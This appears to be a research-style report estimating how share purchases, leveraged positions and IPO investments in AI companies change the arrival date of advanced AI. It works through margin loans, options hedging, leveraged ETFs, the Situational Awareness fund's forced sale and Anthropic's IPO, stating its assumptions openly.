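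The companies' other businesses may not protect them as well as Todd expected. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reported that growth in Amazon's advertising fell to 11% in the third quarter of 2026, the slowest since the company began reporting the figure separately in 2022. Alphabet's advertising sales were also slowing, partly because AI answers earn less than ordinary search results. Both companies still kept their spending plans for the year. Some of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so that revenue would fall if a crash left those labs short of money.

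Companies that rent out AI chips would be in trouble much sooner. By late November 2026, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. At that rate, borrowing another $1 billion would cost CoreWeave about $180 million a year in interest. Anthropic's shares were trading well below the $83 offer price by then, but the company had already received the money from its IPO.

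When a chip-rental company goes bankrupt, its chips still exist. Members of LessWrong have pointed out that a crash could leave more compute than the remaining customers need, making it very cheap. Surviving laboratories could then run more experiments per dollar, at least until the chips wore out. One person worried that researchers with cheap compute and less pressure to sell products would look for better kinds of AI.

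Suppose a crash stopped yearly spending from rising but didn't reduce it. If the stock of compute had tripled over the past year and chips kept getting 30% more cost-effective each year, the stock would still grow by about 87% in the next year and 60% in the year after. After two years, the world would have roughly as much compute as it would have had after one year of continued tripling. So a two-year freeze in spending would cause a delay of about a year, and the delay would grow if the freeze continued.

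*Finance and AI Timelines*, a LessWrong post, argued that a falling market would change what laboratories work on as well as how much they spend. It responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research within a few years. The author thought investors would demand profits, so laboratories would move people and compute from building a superhuman AI researcher to products such as customer-service chatbots. The author expected companies to have to do this within 12 to 18 months.

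Demand for coding tools has weakened that argument. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with demand growing especially fast for coding and for AI that carries out tasks by itself. A laboratory under pressure to make money could therefore keep working on some of the abilities it would need to automate its own research. The author had also doubted *AI 2027*'s projection that data-centre investment would reach half a trillion dollars a year. The four largest hyperscalers alone now spend more than that, though not all of it on data centres.

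One person who replied to the post thought OpenAI's investors had little desire to make it stop racing, and the main way to improve its profits would be to cut research. Another pointed out that Google had recently reached the front of the race while remaining very profitable. If investors stopped funding independent laboratories, Google could continue, Microsoft and Amazon might support OpenAI and Anthropic, and the US and Chinese governments might pay to avoid falling behind each other. The same person thought a slowdown would give supporters of a pause another chance to seek an agreement between the two countries.

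## What leverage adds

An investor who is confident about AI shares may want more of them than their savings can buy. They can borrow from a broker, buy call options or put money into a leveraged fund. In each case someone buys more shares than the investor could have bought alone, but sells some of the extra shares when the price falls.

### Margin loans

A margin loan is a loan from a broker, secured by the investor's shares. Someone with $10,000 who borrows another $10,000 can buy $20,000 of shares, which at first doubles the demand they add. The borrowed half comes from outside the stock market, so it works more like a switch from bonds into shares than a switch between companies, and probably raises AI companies' value by more per dollar.

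In the US, the investor's stake, which is the shares' value minus the loan, must generally be at least a quarter of the shares' value, and many brokers require more. If the price falls by a third, the shares are worth $13,333 and the investor still owes $10,000, so their stake is exactly a quarter. If the price falls further, the broker makes a margin call, a demand that the investor add cash or sell shares. After a 40% fall, the shares are worth $12,000 and the investor's stake is $2,000. That stake meets the minimum for only $8,000 of shares, so an investor who doesn't add cash must sell $4,000 of them.

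Many borrowers buy more shares after a price rise, though nothing forces them to. Say an investor buys $20,000 of shares, half with their own money and half with borrowed money. If the price rises by 50%, they have $30,000 of shares and still owe $10,000. To get back to two-to-one leverage, they would have to borrow another $10,000 and buy more shares with it.

### Call options

The seller of a call option is often a dealer, a firm that trades with investors and tries not to bet on prices. The dealer would lose money if the share price rose, so it buys some shares as a hedge. How many it buys depends on the option's delta, which is how much the option's price changes when the share price rises by $1.

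Suppose a share trades at $100, and an investor buys calls that give them the right to buy 1,000 shares at $125 at any time in the next year. If the calls have a delta of 0.4, a $1 rise in the share price makes them worth $400 more. To hedge, the dealer who sold the calls buys 400 shares for about $40,000, since those shares would gain the same $400. For a share as volatile as many AI shares, the calls might cost $9,000, so each dollar spent on calls creates more than four times as much demand for the shares as a dollar spent buying them directly.

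The dealer keeps adjusting the hedge because delta changes with the share price. At $110, the delta of these calls would be about 0.5, so the dealer would buy another 100 shares. At $90 it would be about 0.3, and the dealer would sell 100. If the price is still below $125 at the end of the year, the calls expire worthless and the dealer sells its remaining shares.

The dealer may also need fewer shares than this, or none. A shareholder who wants extra income might sell the dealer the same calls, backed by shares they already own. The dealer's two positions then cancel out, and it has nothing to hedge. So $40,000 is closer to an upper limit than to an average.

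Noah Kreutter, a former volatility trader who took part in Habryka and colleagues' dialogue, liked calls that expire in several years because they offer "cheap, non recourse leverage". The buyer can lose everything they paid for the calls, but no lender can take their other savings. Zvi was more hesitant because options cost more to trade than shares and can complicate taxes. Kreutter's point is a good reason to prefer calls to a margin loan. It makes less difference to the share price, because the dealer still sells shares as the price falls, even though the owner of a call never gets a margin call.

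### Leveraged funds

A leveraged exchange-traded fund (ETF) aims to deliver a multiple, usually two or three, of the daily return on a share or an index. It borrows to buy shares, or makes contracts with banks that buy shares as a hedge. A dollar invested in a two-times fund therefore leads to about $2 of buying straight away.

The fund also has to trade every day to keep its leverage constant:

**shares to buy = L × (L − 1) × assets × the day's return**

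Here L is the multiple, and a negative result means the fund sells. A two-times fund with $5 billion of assets starts the day with $10 billion of shares. If the shares rise 5%, it has $10.5 billion of shares and $5.5 billion of assets. It needs $11 billion of shares, so it buys $0.5 billion. If the shares fall 5%, it has $9.5 billion of shares and $4.5 billion of assets. It needs only $9 billion of shares, so it sells $0.5 billion. A three-times fund of the same size would trade $1.5 billion after either move.

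Inverse funds, which gain when a share falls, trade in the same direction as leveraged funds. For L = −1, L × (L − 1) is 2, the same as for a two-times fund. When the share rises, an inverse fund loses money and must shrink its bet against the share, which it does by buying.

The table compares the three methods for an investor who puts in $10,000. It assumes that the dealer hedges the calls entirely with shares.

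| Method | Buying at first | After a 10% rise | After a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-one margin loan | $20,000 | No trade required | No trade required |
| One-year calls from the example | $44,000 | Buys $12,000 | Sells $10,000 |
| Two-times fund | $20,000 | Buys $2,000 | Sells $2,000 |

If a share rises by 5% and returns to its old price the next day, the $5 billion fund buys $0.5 billion and then sells slightly more than that, so its trades have almost no lasting effect on demand. Over a long trend, the trades add up. If the price doubles steadily, a two-times fund roughly quadruples in value and ends up owning twice as many shares as it started with, or half as many if the price halves steadily.

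### How much leveraged money is in AI shares

US investors have borrowed much more against their shares since the AI boom began. Dukascopy's *Analysis of FINRA Margin Statistics* (2026) shows margin debt rising from $635.3 billion in October 2023 to $1.28 trillion in January 2026. *FINRA Margin Debt*, a page on the data site Convex, shows $1.30 trillion by about June. A Federal Reserve series, FRED's *Security Brokers and Dealers; Receivables Due from Customers* (2026), shows customers owing brokers only $622 billion in the first quarter, presumably because it covers different firms and loans.

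Nobody publishes how much of this debt paid for AI shares. FINRA's *Margin Statistics*, the source of the larger figures, gives the total that customers owe but not a breakdown by company. If AI companies make up the same fraction of the debt as of the S&P 500, nearly 30%, investors have borrowed a little under $400 billion to own their shares. The true figure could easily be higher, since people who borrow to invest tend to favor volatile ones.

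Zhang Yaqi's *杠杆资金正在绑架AI行情？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports a Bloomberg analysis of about 800 leveraged funds that bet on rising share prices. AI companies accounted for 58% of the funds' exposure in mid-2026, up from 26% in 2022, and ten companies, including Nvidia, SK Hynix and Micron, made up two thirds of that. Leveraged ETFs worldwide had about $250 billion of assets.

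The bank Nomura estimated that when these funds were largest, in June, they had to trade about $10 billion of securities for every 1% move in prices. This fits the formula, which gives $5 billion if all $250 billion were in two-times funds and $15 billion if it were all in three-times funds.

If AI shares account for 58% of the trading too, the funds buy $5.8 billion of them after a 1% rise. Suppose AI companies are worth a total of $15 trillion, so that a 1% rise adds $150 billion. At a price multiplier of one, the funds' buying would increase the 1% rise to about 1.04%. The immediate effect could be several times larger, because the funds do most of this trading in the last few minutes of the day, when they have to accept whatever price they can get.

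### The Korean chip funds

The effect is also larger where the funds concentrate on a few companies. In May 2026, South Korean regulators allowed two-times funds that each track a single company, either Samsung or SK Hynix, the country's two big memory makers. The funds' assets peaked at 17.6 trillion won (about $13 billion), then dropped to 9.92 trillion as chip shares fell more than 30%, according to *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026). A similar SK Hynix fund in Hong Kong peaked at nearly $17 billion. Zhang reports that trading in leveraged funds tied to the two companies at one point made up 70% of the Seoul market's daily turnover, and that Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, became more volatile than bitcoin.

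Much of that turnover was investors trading the funds with one another, which needn't involve any Samsung shares. Chip shares were also volatile for other reasons. On 15 October, when the KOSPI fell 7.57%, investors were worried about a new Chinese memory chip, and foreigners were selling heavily. According to Newspim's *반도체株 급락에 레버리지 ETF 22%대↓* (2026), two-times SK Hynix funds lost about 22% that day, so SK Hynix must have fallen about 11%. If the Korean funds were still as large as in late July and Samsung fell as much as SK Hynix, the formula implies that the funds had to sell 2.2 trillion won of shares, or about $1.6 billion.

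New investment can offset part of such selling, so a calculation that ignores it overestimates how much the funds sell. On the same day, investors hoping for a rebound put a net 138 billion won into a large leveraged fund that tracks the Korean market. At two-times leverage, that money buys about 276 billion won of shares.

The funds' losses may have a longer-lasting effect than their daily trades. Customers of ten large Korean brokers lost about 2.3 trillion won on single-company leveraged products between late May and mid-August, according to The Business Times' *South Korean investors suffer US$1.7 billion losses from leveraged ETFs*. People who lost money have less to invest in chip companies, and may not want to invest in them again. Regulators began to impose limits in July, including a temporary ban on new listings and larger minimum deposits.

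### What a fund's filings show

Large investment managers in the US must list many of their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. People often use these forms to see what AI-focused funds are buying, but the forms can be very misleading about options. A manager reports a call at the value of the shares it covers, so a call on $100,000 of shares appears as $100,000 whether its delta is 0.1 or 0.9. The form doesn't give the exercise price, the expiry date or what the manager paid. It also leaves out loans, bets against shares, options the manager has sold and stakes in private companies.

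The best-known AI fund is Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded in 2024. Its filing for March 2026 listed positions totaling $13.7 billion, 71.8% of them in options, according to *Situational Awareness LP*, an automated summary of its filings. Hedgeweek's *Former OpenAI researcher’s hedge fund builds huge AP chips options book* (2026) reported that the fund had large positions in put options on Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and other chip companies. A put is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. Dealers who sell puts hedge by selling the shares, so the fund did not put $13.7 billion into AI, and much of that sum probably pushed chip shares down.

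Three months later the fund reported $20.2 billion in holdings and no options, according to HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP*. The reported total had risen by 48%, but its shares and ordinary funds had grown about fivefold, from $3.9 billion. Part of that growth came from rising prices rather than new purchases.

The fund's filing for 30 September lists calls on about $1.04 billion of securities, based on the positions in Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). Dealers would have hedged these with about $420 million of shares if the average delta was 0.4, or $840 million if it was 0.8. The fund submitted the filing in mid-November, but it doesn't show whether the fund still owned any of these calls after AI shares fell sharply in October.

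The problem is worse for firms that trade options as a business. The hedge fund Citadel reported $182 billion of holdings at the end of September without options, and almost $900 billion with them, according to the German article *Ken Griffin Depot*. It had calls on $13.5 billion of Nvidia shares, puts on $8.7 billion, and about $2.7 billion of the shares themselves. Citadel's overall bet on Nvidia could be large, small or negative, because the filing doesn't show the trades that offset these options.

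### How Situational Awareness had to sell

Situational Awareness gained 439% in the first half of 2026, partly with borrowed money. AI shares then fell, and Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen (2026) reported for Reuters that the portfolio lost 67% of its value in July. The fund had to give up most of its $16 billion of listed shares, and Citadel bought the bulk of them in less than a day.

At first it wasn't clear whether lenders had forced the sale. CNA's *Citadel buys most of Situational's stock holdings after AI share rout* said only that the fund had to raise money or sell. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, later described "a barrage of margin calls". The fund was also losing money on its bets against software companies, whose shares rose in the same weeks.

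Barchart's *Billionaire Ken Griffin Just Saved Situational Awareness* (2026) put the fund's leverage at roughly four times its capital. That seems too high for the whole portfolio. A fund that holds $4 of shares for each dollar of its own capital loses all of that capital if the shares fall by 25%, and some of this fund's main holdings traded at half their peak. The figure may cover only the listed shares, or it may describe the fund's leverage after losses had reduced its capital.

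High leverage makes forced sales grow quickly. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its own money and borrows $3 billion to own $4 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $3.6 billion, and the fund's own money falls to $600 million. To return to four-to-one, it must sell $1.2 billion of shares, a third of its remaining holding. Its selling lowers the share price, which may trigger margin calls for other borrowers. If every $1 billion of forced sales causes another $300 million, an initial $1 billion eventually leads to a total of about $1.4 billion.

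Citadel's purchase interrupted this process. Citadel paid at least 10% less than the market price, and Situational Awareness's investors took that loss, not the companies. Citadel then sold shares in nearly 100 large trades worth over $4 billion and within weeks had shed more than 80% of the portfolio's risk, according to Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip*.

### Brief and lasting changes in price

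In the five trading days after the sale, CoreWeave rose 47%, the memory maker SanDisk 33% and SK Hynix 19%, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). This suggests that forced selling, and fear of more of it, had pushed prices down for only days or weeks. But Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft confirmed their spending plans at about the same time, which was good news for their suppliers, so nobody can say how much of the rebound came from the end of the forced selling.

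A price change that lasts two weeks has very little effect on AI spending. Suppose leveraged funds buy $500 million of a company's shares and sell them ten days later. With a price multiplier of 1 and a pass-through of 1 cent per dollar a year, they add about $140,000 to AI spending. If the funds kept the shares for five years, the extra spending would be $25 million.

The main exception is a company that is selling shares. If leveraged buying raises Meta's share price by 1% when Meta agrees the price of a $25 billion sale, Meta can raise another $250 million from the same number of shares. Alphabet could raise slightly more through its at-the-market programme on days when leveraged funds push its share price up, but it would raise less on days when they push the price down, so much of the effect would cancel out over a long programme.

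### When leverage reduces AI spending

A leveraged investor may have to sell just when AI companies most need investors' money. Suppose two people each have $500,000 to invest in the same company for five years. One buys $500,000 of shares. The other borrows another $500,000 and buys $1 million of shares. Later, the share price halves and stays there. This wipes out the borrower, and their broker sells all their shares, while the first investor keeps theirs.

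With the same multiplier and pass-through as before, the borrower adds $10,000 a year to the company's AI spending until the crash and nothing afterwards. The other investor adds $5,000 a year before the crash and $2,500 a year after it, because the same stake is then worth half as much. If the crash comes after three years, the borrower adds $30,000 over five years and the other investor $20,000. If it comes after one year, the borrower adds $10,000 and the other investor $15,000. The two totals are equal if the crash comes after about 20 months.

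The result also depends on whether a dollar of market value matters more in a crash. Baker and colleagues' model suggests it does for companies short of cash, because a low price discourages them from selling shares to pay for projects. If pass-through tripled to 3 cents after the crash, the borrower would need three years before the crash to match the other investor. But pass-through could also fall if companies stopped selling shares and cut their plans to what they could afford.

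Small companies that rent out AI chips are the most exposed to this, because they depend on outside money and leveraged investors often like them. At the end of September, Situational Awareness owned about $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian chip-rental company. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October.

The example also assumes that a crash leaves the borrower with nothing, which isn't always true. Situational Awareness lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Its earlier gains were large enough that it could buy AI shares again two months after the forced sale.

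## The effect at different scales of investment

With every factor at its working value, a lasting $1 billion position in a company such as Meta brings advanced AI about four and a half minutes closer. The table shows the calculation for this purchase with every factor at the low end of its range, at its working value and at the high end. The pass-through range is the one for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

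| Step for a $1 billion purchase | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price multiplier | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Added market value | $100 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Pass-through per dollar | 0.1 cents | 1 cent | 3 cents |
| Extra AI spending per year | $100,000 | $10 million | $60 million |
| Time saved per extra $1 million a year | 3 seconds | 27 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Time saved | 0.3 seconds | 4.5 minutes | 5 hours |

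The middle column is the calculation:

**$1 billion × 1 × 0.01 = $10 million a year, and 10 × 27 seconds = 270 seconds**

Other purchases follow in proportion.

| Purchase | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.000003 seconds | 0.0027 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| $1 million | 0.0003 seconds | 0.27 seconds | 18 seconds |
| $1 billion | 0.3 seconds | 4.5 minutes | 5 hours |
| $100 billion | 30 seconds | 7.5 hours | 21 days |

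These figures assume that the investor would otherwise have owned other companies' shares and will keep the position for years. Borrowing enough to double the position doubles the effect for as long as the loan lasts. Buying later has a smaller effect. If spending in 2027 reaches the upper estimate that LaC News24 cites, a $1 billion purchase that year would save only 2.8 minutes.

### Which assumptions matter most

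The high result is 60,000 times the low one, but reaching either end would require all three working figures to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel. The ranges span factors of 20, 30 and 100, and independent errors in a product combine as:

**√((ln 20)² + (ln 30)² + (ln 100)²) ≈ 6.46, and e^6.46 ≈ 640**

For a $1 billion purchase, this gives a range of roughly 3 seconds to half an hour, with a logarithmic midpoint of 73 seconds. The estimate of 4.5 minutes is more likely to be too high than too low, because the working figures for the price multiplier and pass-through are proportionally closer to the tops of their ranges than to the bottoms.

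The estimate of time saved per dollar has the widest range, and much of that range depends on which company gets the money. An extra $1 million a year saves a little under five minutes at Anthropic and 27 seconds at a typical hyperscaler. Anthropic also has a higher working pass-through, at 3 cents per dollar invested compared with 0.1 cents for Nvidia. Buying $1 billion of Anthropic shares saves about 2.4 hours, compared with 27 seconds for the same amount of Nvidia shares. The investor's choice of company changes the time saved by a factor of about 300, which is more than the uncertainty in any single step.

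For someone who has already chosen a hyperscaler to invest in, pass-through is probably the estimate most worth improving, because almost none of the evidence on it comes from companies that large.

### Where the effect stops being proportional

A $100 billion purchase probably doesn't have exactly 100 times the effect of a $1 billion purchase. The time-saved formula accounts for little of the difference, because it is almost a straight line over small changes in spending, and in the middle case the $100 billion purchase adds only $1 billion a year to the hyperscalers' roughly $730 billion.

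People would notice a $100 billion purchase. Investors traded around $30 billion of Nvidia shares on an ordinary day in 2025, so someone who bought a tenth of each day's volume would need about 33 trading days to spend $100 billion. In the US, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it, and $100 billion would buy about 6% of Meta. Other investors might copy the purchase, or wait for the price to rise and then sell.

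Meta's managers would notice too, because the sum is slightly larger than the company's entire record fundraising plan. According to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*, that plan includes up to $60 billion of shares that Meta expects to start selling gradually in early 2027. In response to such a large purchase, Meta might sell shares that it would otherwise have kept. The purchase would then fund the company directly, and its effect could be many times larger than 7.5 hours.

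Physical limits reduce the effect of each additional dollar as investment grows. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named power, land and supply chains as constraints on computing capacity, according to Mint's *Alphabet's AI Push*. The first extra billion dollars might pay for the last available site with a power connection, and the next billion for a site that has to wait for one.

### Earlier public estimates

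Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how a shift of $1 million or $1 billion in demand for AI shares would affect AI timelines. They expected investment to change much less than demand, partly because private companies seek only a limited amount at a time. The person they asked was mainly concerned about conflicts of interest and bad publicity, and gave no number. This report's middle estimates are about a quarter of a second for $1 million and 4.5 minutes for $1 billion.

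The METR employee who replied to ashl guessed that half of a $5 billion investment in Nvidia would reach the build-out. Over five years, that is $500 million a year, which would bring AI forward by 3.75 hours at 27 seconds per million dollars. Using the working estimate of Nvidia's pass-through instead, the speed-up is a little over two minutes. The employee deliberately chose a guess unfavourable to their own case for investing and donating, so correcting it strengthens that case.

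In the exchange with Hillebrandt, one participant estimated that investors would have to give up about $10 billion to reduce the largest technology companies' output by 1%. On the working figures, they would have to sell about $730 billion of shares to reduce the hyperscalers' spending by 1%. The two estimates are consistent if selling the shares costs investors 1.4% of that amount, or about $10 billion, which is plausible.

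The 1% reduction would delay advanced AI by about 2.3 days. The participant wasn't sure that reducing these companies' output would be good.

### Buying new shares from Anthropic

Buying new shares can have a much larger effect. Suppose a pension fund buys $1 billion of shares in Anthropic's IPO, and nobody else would have supplied the money. If Anthropic spends it evenly over five years, that is $200 million a year, which brings advanced AI nearly 16 hours closer.

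But other investors would have supplied nearly all of it. Investors ordered more than $600 billion of shares when only $93.5 billion were on offer, and more than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that applied got nothing, according to Hughes in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*. These totals exaggerate demand, because such orders are nonbinding and padded, as Ehsan (2026) warned in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders for $81 Billion*. A fund that expects to receive a sixth of its order has a reason to order more than it wants.

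But Anthropic did respond to the demand. A week before the listing, the company and its founders hoped to raise at most $64.4 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). They then offered about 19% more shares at a higher price and raised $81.3 billion, before the banks took up their option on extra shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Strong demand therefore brought in about $17 billion more, or about 6 cents for each dollar of real orders if half of the orders were real.

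The pension fund's $1 billion then gave Anthropic an extra $60 million, or $12 million a year for five years, which saves 57 minutes. The investors it displaced still had $940 million to spend. If they spent it on Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq, they raised the price as any other buyer would, which adds about $28 million a year using the working figures. That brings the total to $40 million a year, which saves about 3.2 hours. The fund would have saved 2.4 hours by buying on the Nasdaq, so taking part in the IPO increased its effect by only about a third.

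| What the displaced investors do | Extra spending per year | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was waiting, so the fund displaces no one | $200 million | 16 hours |
| They buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq | $40 million | 3.2 hours |
| They put the money into something unrelated to AI | $12 million | 57 minutes |

Even the last figure could be too high. Hughes reports that Anthropic had nearly $132 billion of cash at the end of September. With the money from the offering and the private sale to its suppliers, it would have about $250 billion if it had spent nothing since. That would cover three and a half years of computing at the $70 billion it has promised to pay over twelve months. Anthropic's commitments will probably grow, but it may not spend the last $60 million for years.

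The times in the table are based on Anthropic spending $40 billion a year on computing. If it spends less, they are too low, because each extra dollar would be a larger share of the total. Khaleej Times reports computing costs of $5 billion in the third quarter, about half the estimate behind the $40 billion rate. If that $5 billion covers all of Anthropic's computing, the times roughly double.

People disagreed about the same question when Anthropic was a start-up. One of its first investors, who also gives a lot to AI safety, argued on LessWrong that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would otherwise have funded Anthropic from the beginning. A critic thought the company would have had a harder start without investors who shared its founders' concerns about safety, but later accepted that it could probably have raised a few hundred million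 dollars anyway. The investor wasn't sure whether the names of safety-minded backers had helped Anthropic recruit its first employees, which the venture capitalists who would have invested in their place could not have done in the same way.

### Anchor investors and small companies

An anchor investor commits early to a large part of an offering, which can reassure other investors. Berkshire Hathaway anchored Alphabet's share sale in June 2026 with $10 billion, and Alphabet then enlarged the plan from $80 billion to $84.75 billion. Other investors could have replaced Berkshire's own $10 billion, so this estimate counts only the increase. If Berkshire deserves credit for all of it, the extra $4.75 billion comes to $950 million a year over five years, which would bring AI progress forward by about seven hours. Buying $10 billion of Alphabet's existing shares would bring it forward by 45 minutes.

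Few investors have Berkshire's reputation, and the credit is a generous guess. An anchor investor can also be less independent than it looks. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* notes that the chip companies' $4 billion investment is small next to the roughly $110 billion of supply agreements they signed with Meta in February. Other investors may reasonably see the investment as a discount for a good customer and learn little from it about whether Meta's shares are worth buying.

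A modest sum can matter most at a company that other investors are avoiding. In late 2026, several AI infrastructure companies postponed their listings as CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO demand exceeds available shares multiple times*. Suppose one of these companies needs to raise $500 million from shareholders, and banks will lend it another $1 billion if the offering succeeds. An investor offers $100 million, which raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%.

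On average, the investor adds 20% of $1.5 billion, or $300 million, to the company's spending on chips. Spread over five years, that is $60 million a year, which saves 27 minutes. Putting $100 million into Meta's existing shares saves 27 seconds. Investing in the small company has 60 times the effect because the company might fail to raise the money without the investor, and because the banks add to whatever shareholders provide. A chip shortage would reduce both figures.

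Zvi's rule about companies short of funds was meant for this situation. An investor can apply it by checking whether the offering is likely to sell out. Anthropic needs far more money than a small chip-rental company does, but it had buyers waiting.

### Communities and index funds

In *Investing in light of AI risk*, ashl called one person's purchase a drop in the ocean, but hoped the effect might be perceptible if enough people avoided AI shares. Suppose 10,000 people each have $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund with 30% of its money in AI companies. Together they own $300 million of AI shares. If they all switched to funds that hold none, they would delay advanced AI by 81 seconds. Delaying it by one day would take about 11 million such investors.

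Investors can switch without choosing individual companies. ashl suggested funds that own small US companies or European ones. The largest AI-related holding ashl mentioned in a European fund was ASML, which makes machines for chip factories and made up nearly 4% of the fund. If ASML were the fund's only AI-related holding, moving $100,000 there from the S&P 500 would take about $26,000 out of AI shares. This would delay AI by about seven thousandths of a second, and the investor would give up owning most of the world's largest companies.

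Each of the 10,000 people causes about eight thousandths of a second of the 81-second delay. None of them should claim the full 81 seconds, since most of the delay would happen without them. An organiser who convinces 500 people to switch can count those people's effects as well as their own, but should also count the returns those people give up.

Some decision theorists would count the effect of an investment more broadly, because they think a person should choose as if setting a policy for everyone who reasons as they do. An early investor in Anthropic accepted that, from this point of view, it was fair to criticise him for investing in a technology he feared. Someone who had turned down a chance to invest in the company was more doubtful, because he thought people differ so much in their ethics, attitudes to risk and trust in others that the group whose choices depend on the same reasoning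 is probably tiny. He had declined for other reasons, including not wanting to signal approval of the company or become biased in its favour.

A larger group of investors who avoid AI stocks has a larger effect, but it also gives up more in returns. Counting everyone together therefore makes the policy look better only if a large group has more effect per dollar than a small one. That could happen if companies or politicians responded to a visible movement, but a million private decisions to buy a European fund wouldn't be visible in that way.

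### Daily trading and the largest investors

Investors trade $30 billion of Nvidia shares a day, so $1 million changes hands in less than a second. A small buyer can therefore find a seller easily, but the purchase may still have an effect. Much of the trading comes from people who buy and sell within the same day, so they add nothing to demand by the evening. Someone who holds shares for five years adds to demand throughout that time, even if the purchase is tiny next to the day's volume.

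Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, hold shares for years. They were among the main buyers in Anthropic's IPO, according to Hughes. The largest, Norway's, is worth about $2 trillion. If 15% of it is in AI companies, it holds $300 billion of their shares, and selling those shares would delay advanced AI by 22.5 hours under the middle assumptions.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, probably had a larger effect with much less money. OpenAI received about $30 billion of investment from it in 2025. If other investors would have supplied half of that, and OpenAI spends the other half over five years, the investment adds $3 billion a year, or 6% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. With compute growing fourfold a year, this puts OpenAI about 15 days ahead. If OpenAI has a 50% chance of being first to a milestone, the milestone arrives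 about eight days sooner on average.

Ordinary changes in market opinion can move stock values by more than any of these investors' positions are worth. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet together lost nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting results in late October 2026, according to Finance.ua. If the loss lasted and pass-through were 1 cent, it would delay advanced AI by a little under three days.

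### How much money it takes to matter

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by years, so a change of less than a day is unlikely to affect anyone's plans. An extra month might give a government time to finish a law, or a safety team time to finish a set of tests. The table shows how much investment would shift the arrival date by a day or a month under the middle assumptions.

| What the investor does | One day | One month |
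|---|---|---|
| Buys existing shares in Amazon, Alphabet or Meta | $320 billion | $10 trillion |
| Buys existing shares in Anthropic | $10 billion | $350 billion |
| Gives Anthropic new money that nobody else would have supplied | $1.5 billion | $50 billion |

The $10 trillion figure is more than these three companies could absorb, so no investor can speed up AI by a month this way. The one-day figure is also very uncertain. About $5 billion would be enough under the high assumptions for the hyperscalers, but the low assumptions would require more than the value of all the listed shares in the world.

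A private investor will never speed up AI by a full day, but a very small effect can still matter if it affects everyone. Suppose each extra year before advanced AI lowers the chance that it kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point. A one-year delay would then save 80 million lives on average, and a one-second delay would save about 2.5. Under the middle assumptions, buying $10,000 of Meta shares causes 0.007 expected deaths, or one for every $1.5 million invested. DanielW roughly estimated one death for every $2,000 that goes directly into AI development.

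If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, a donation of about $34 would offset the loss of life from the $10,000 purchase. On the high assumptions, that loss is almost half a life, and the donation would have to be about $2,300. Both donation amounts are proportional to the guess about how much safer an extra year makes the world.
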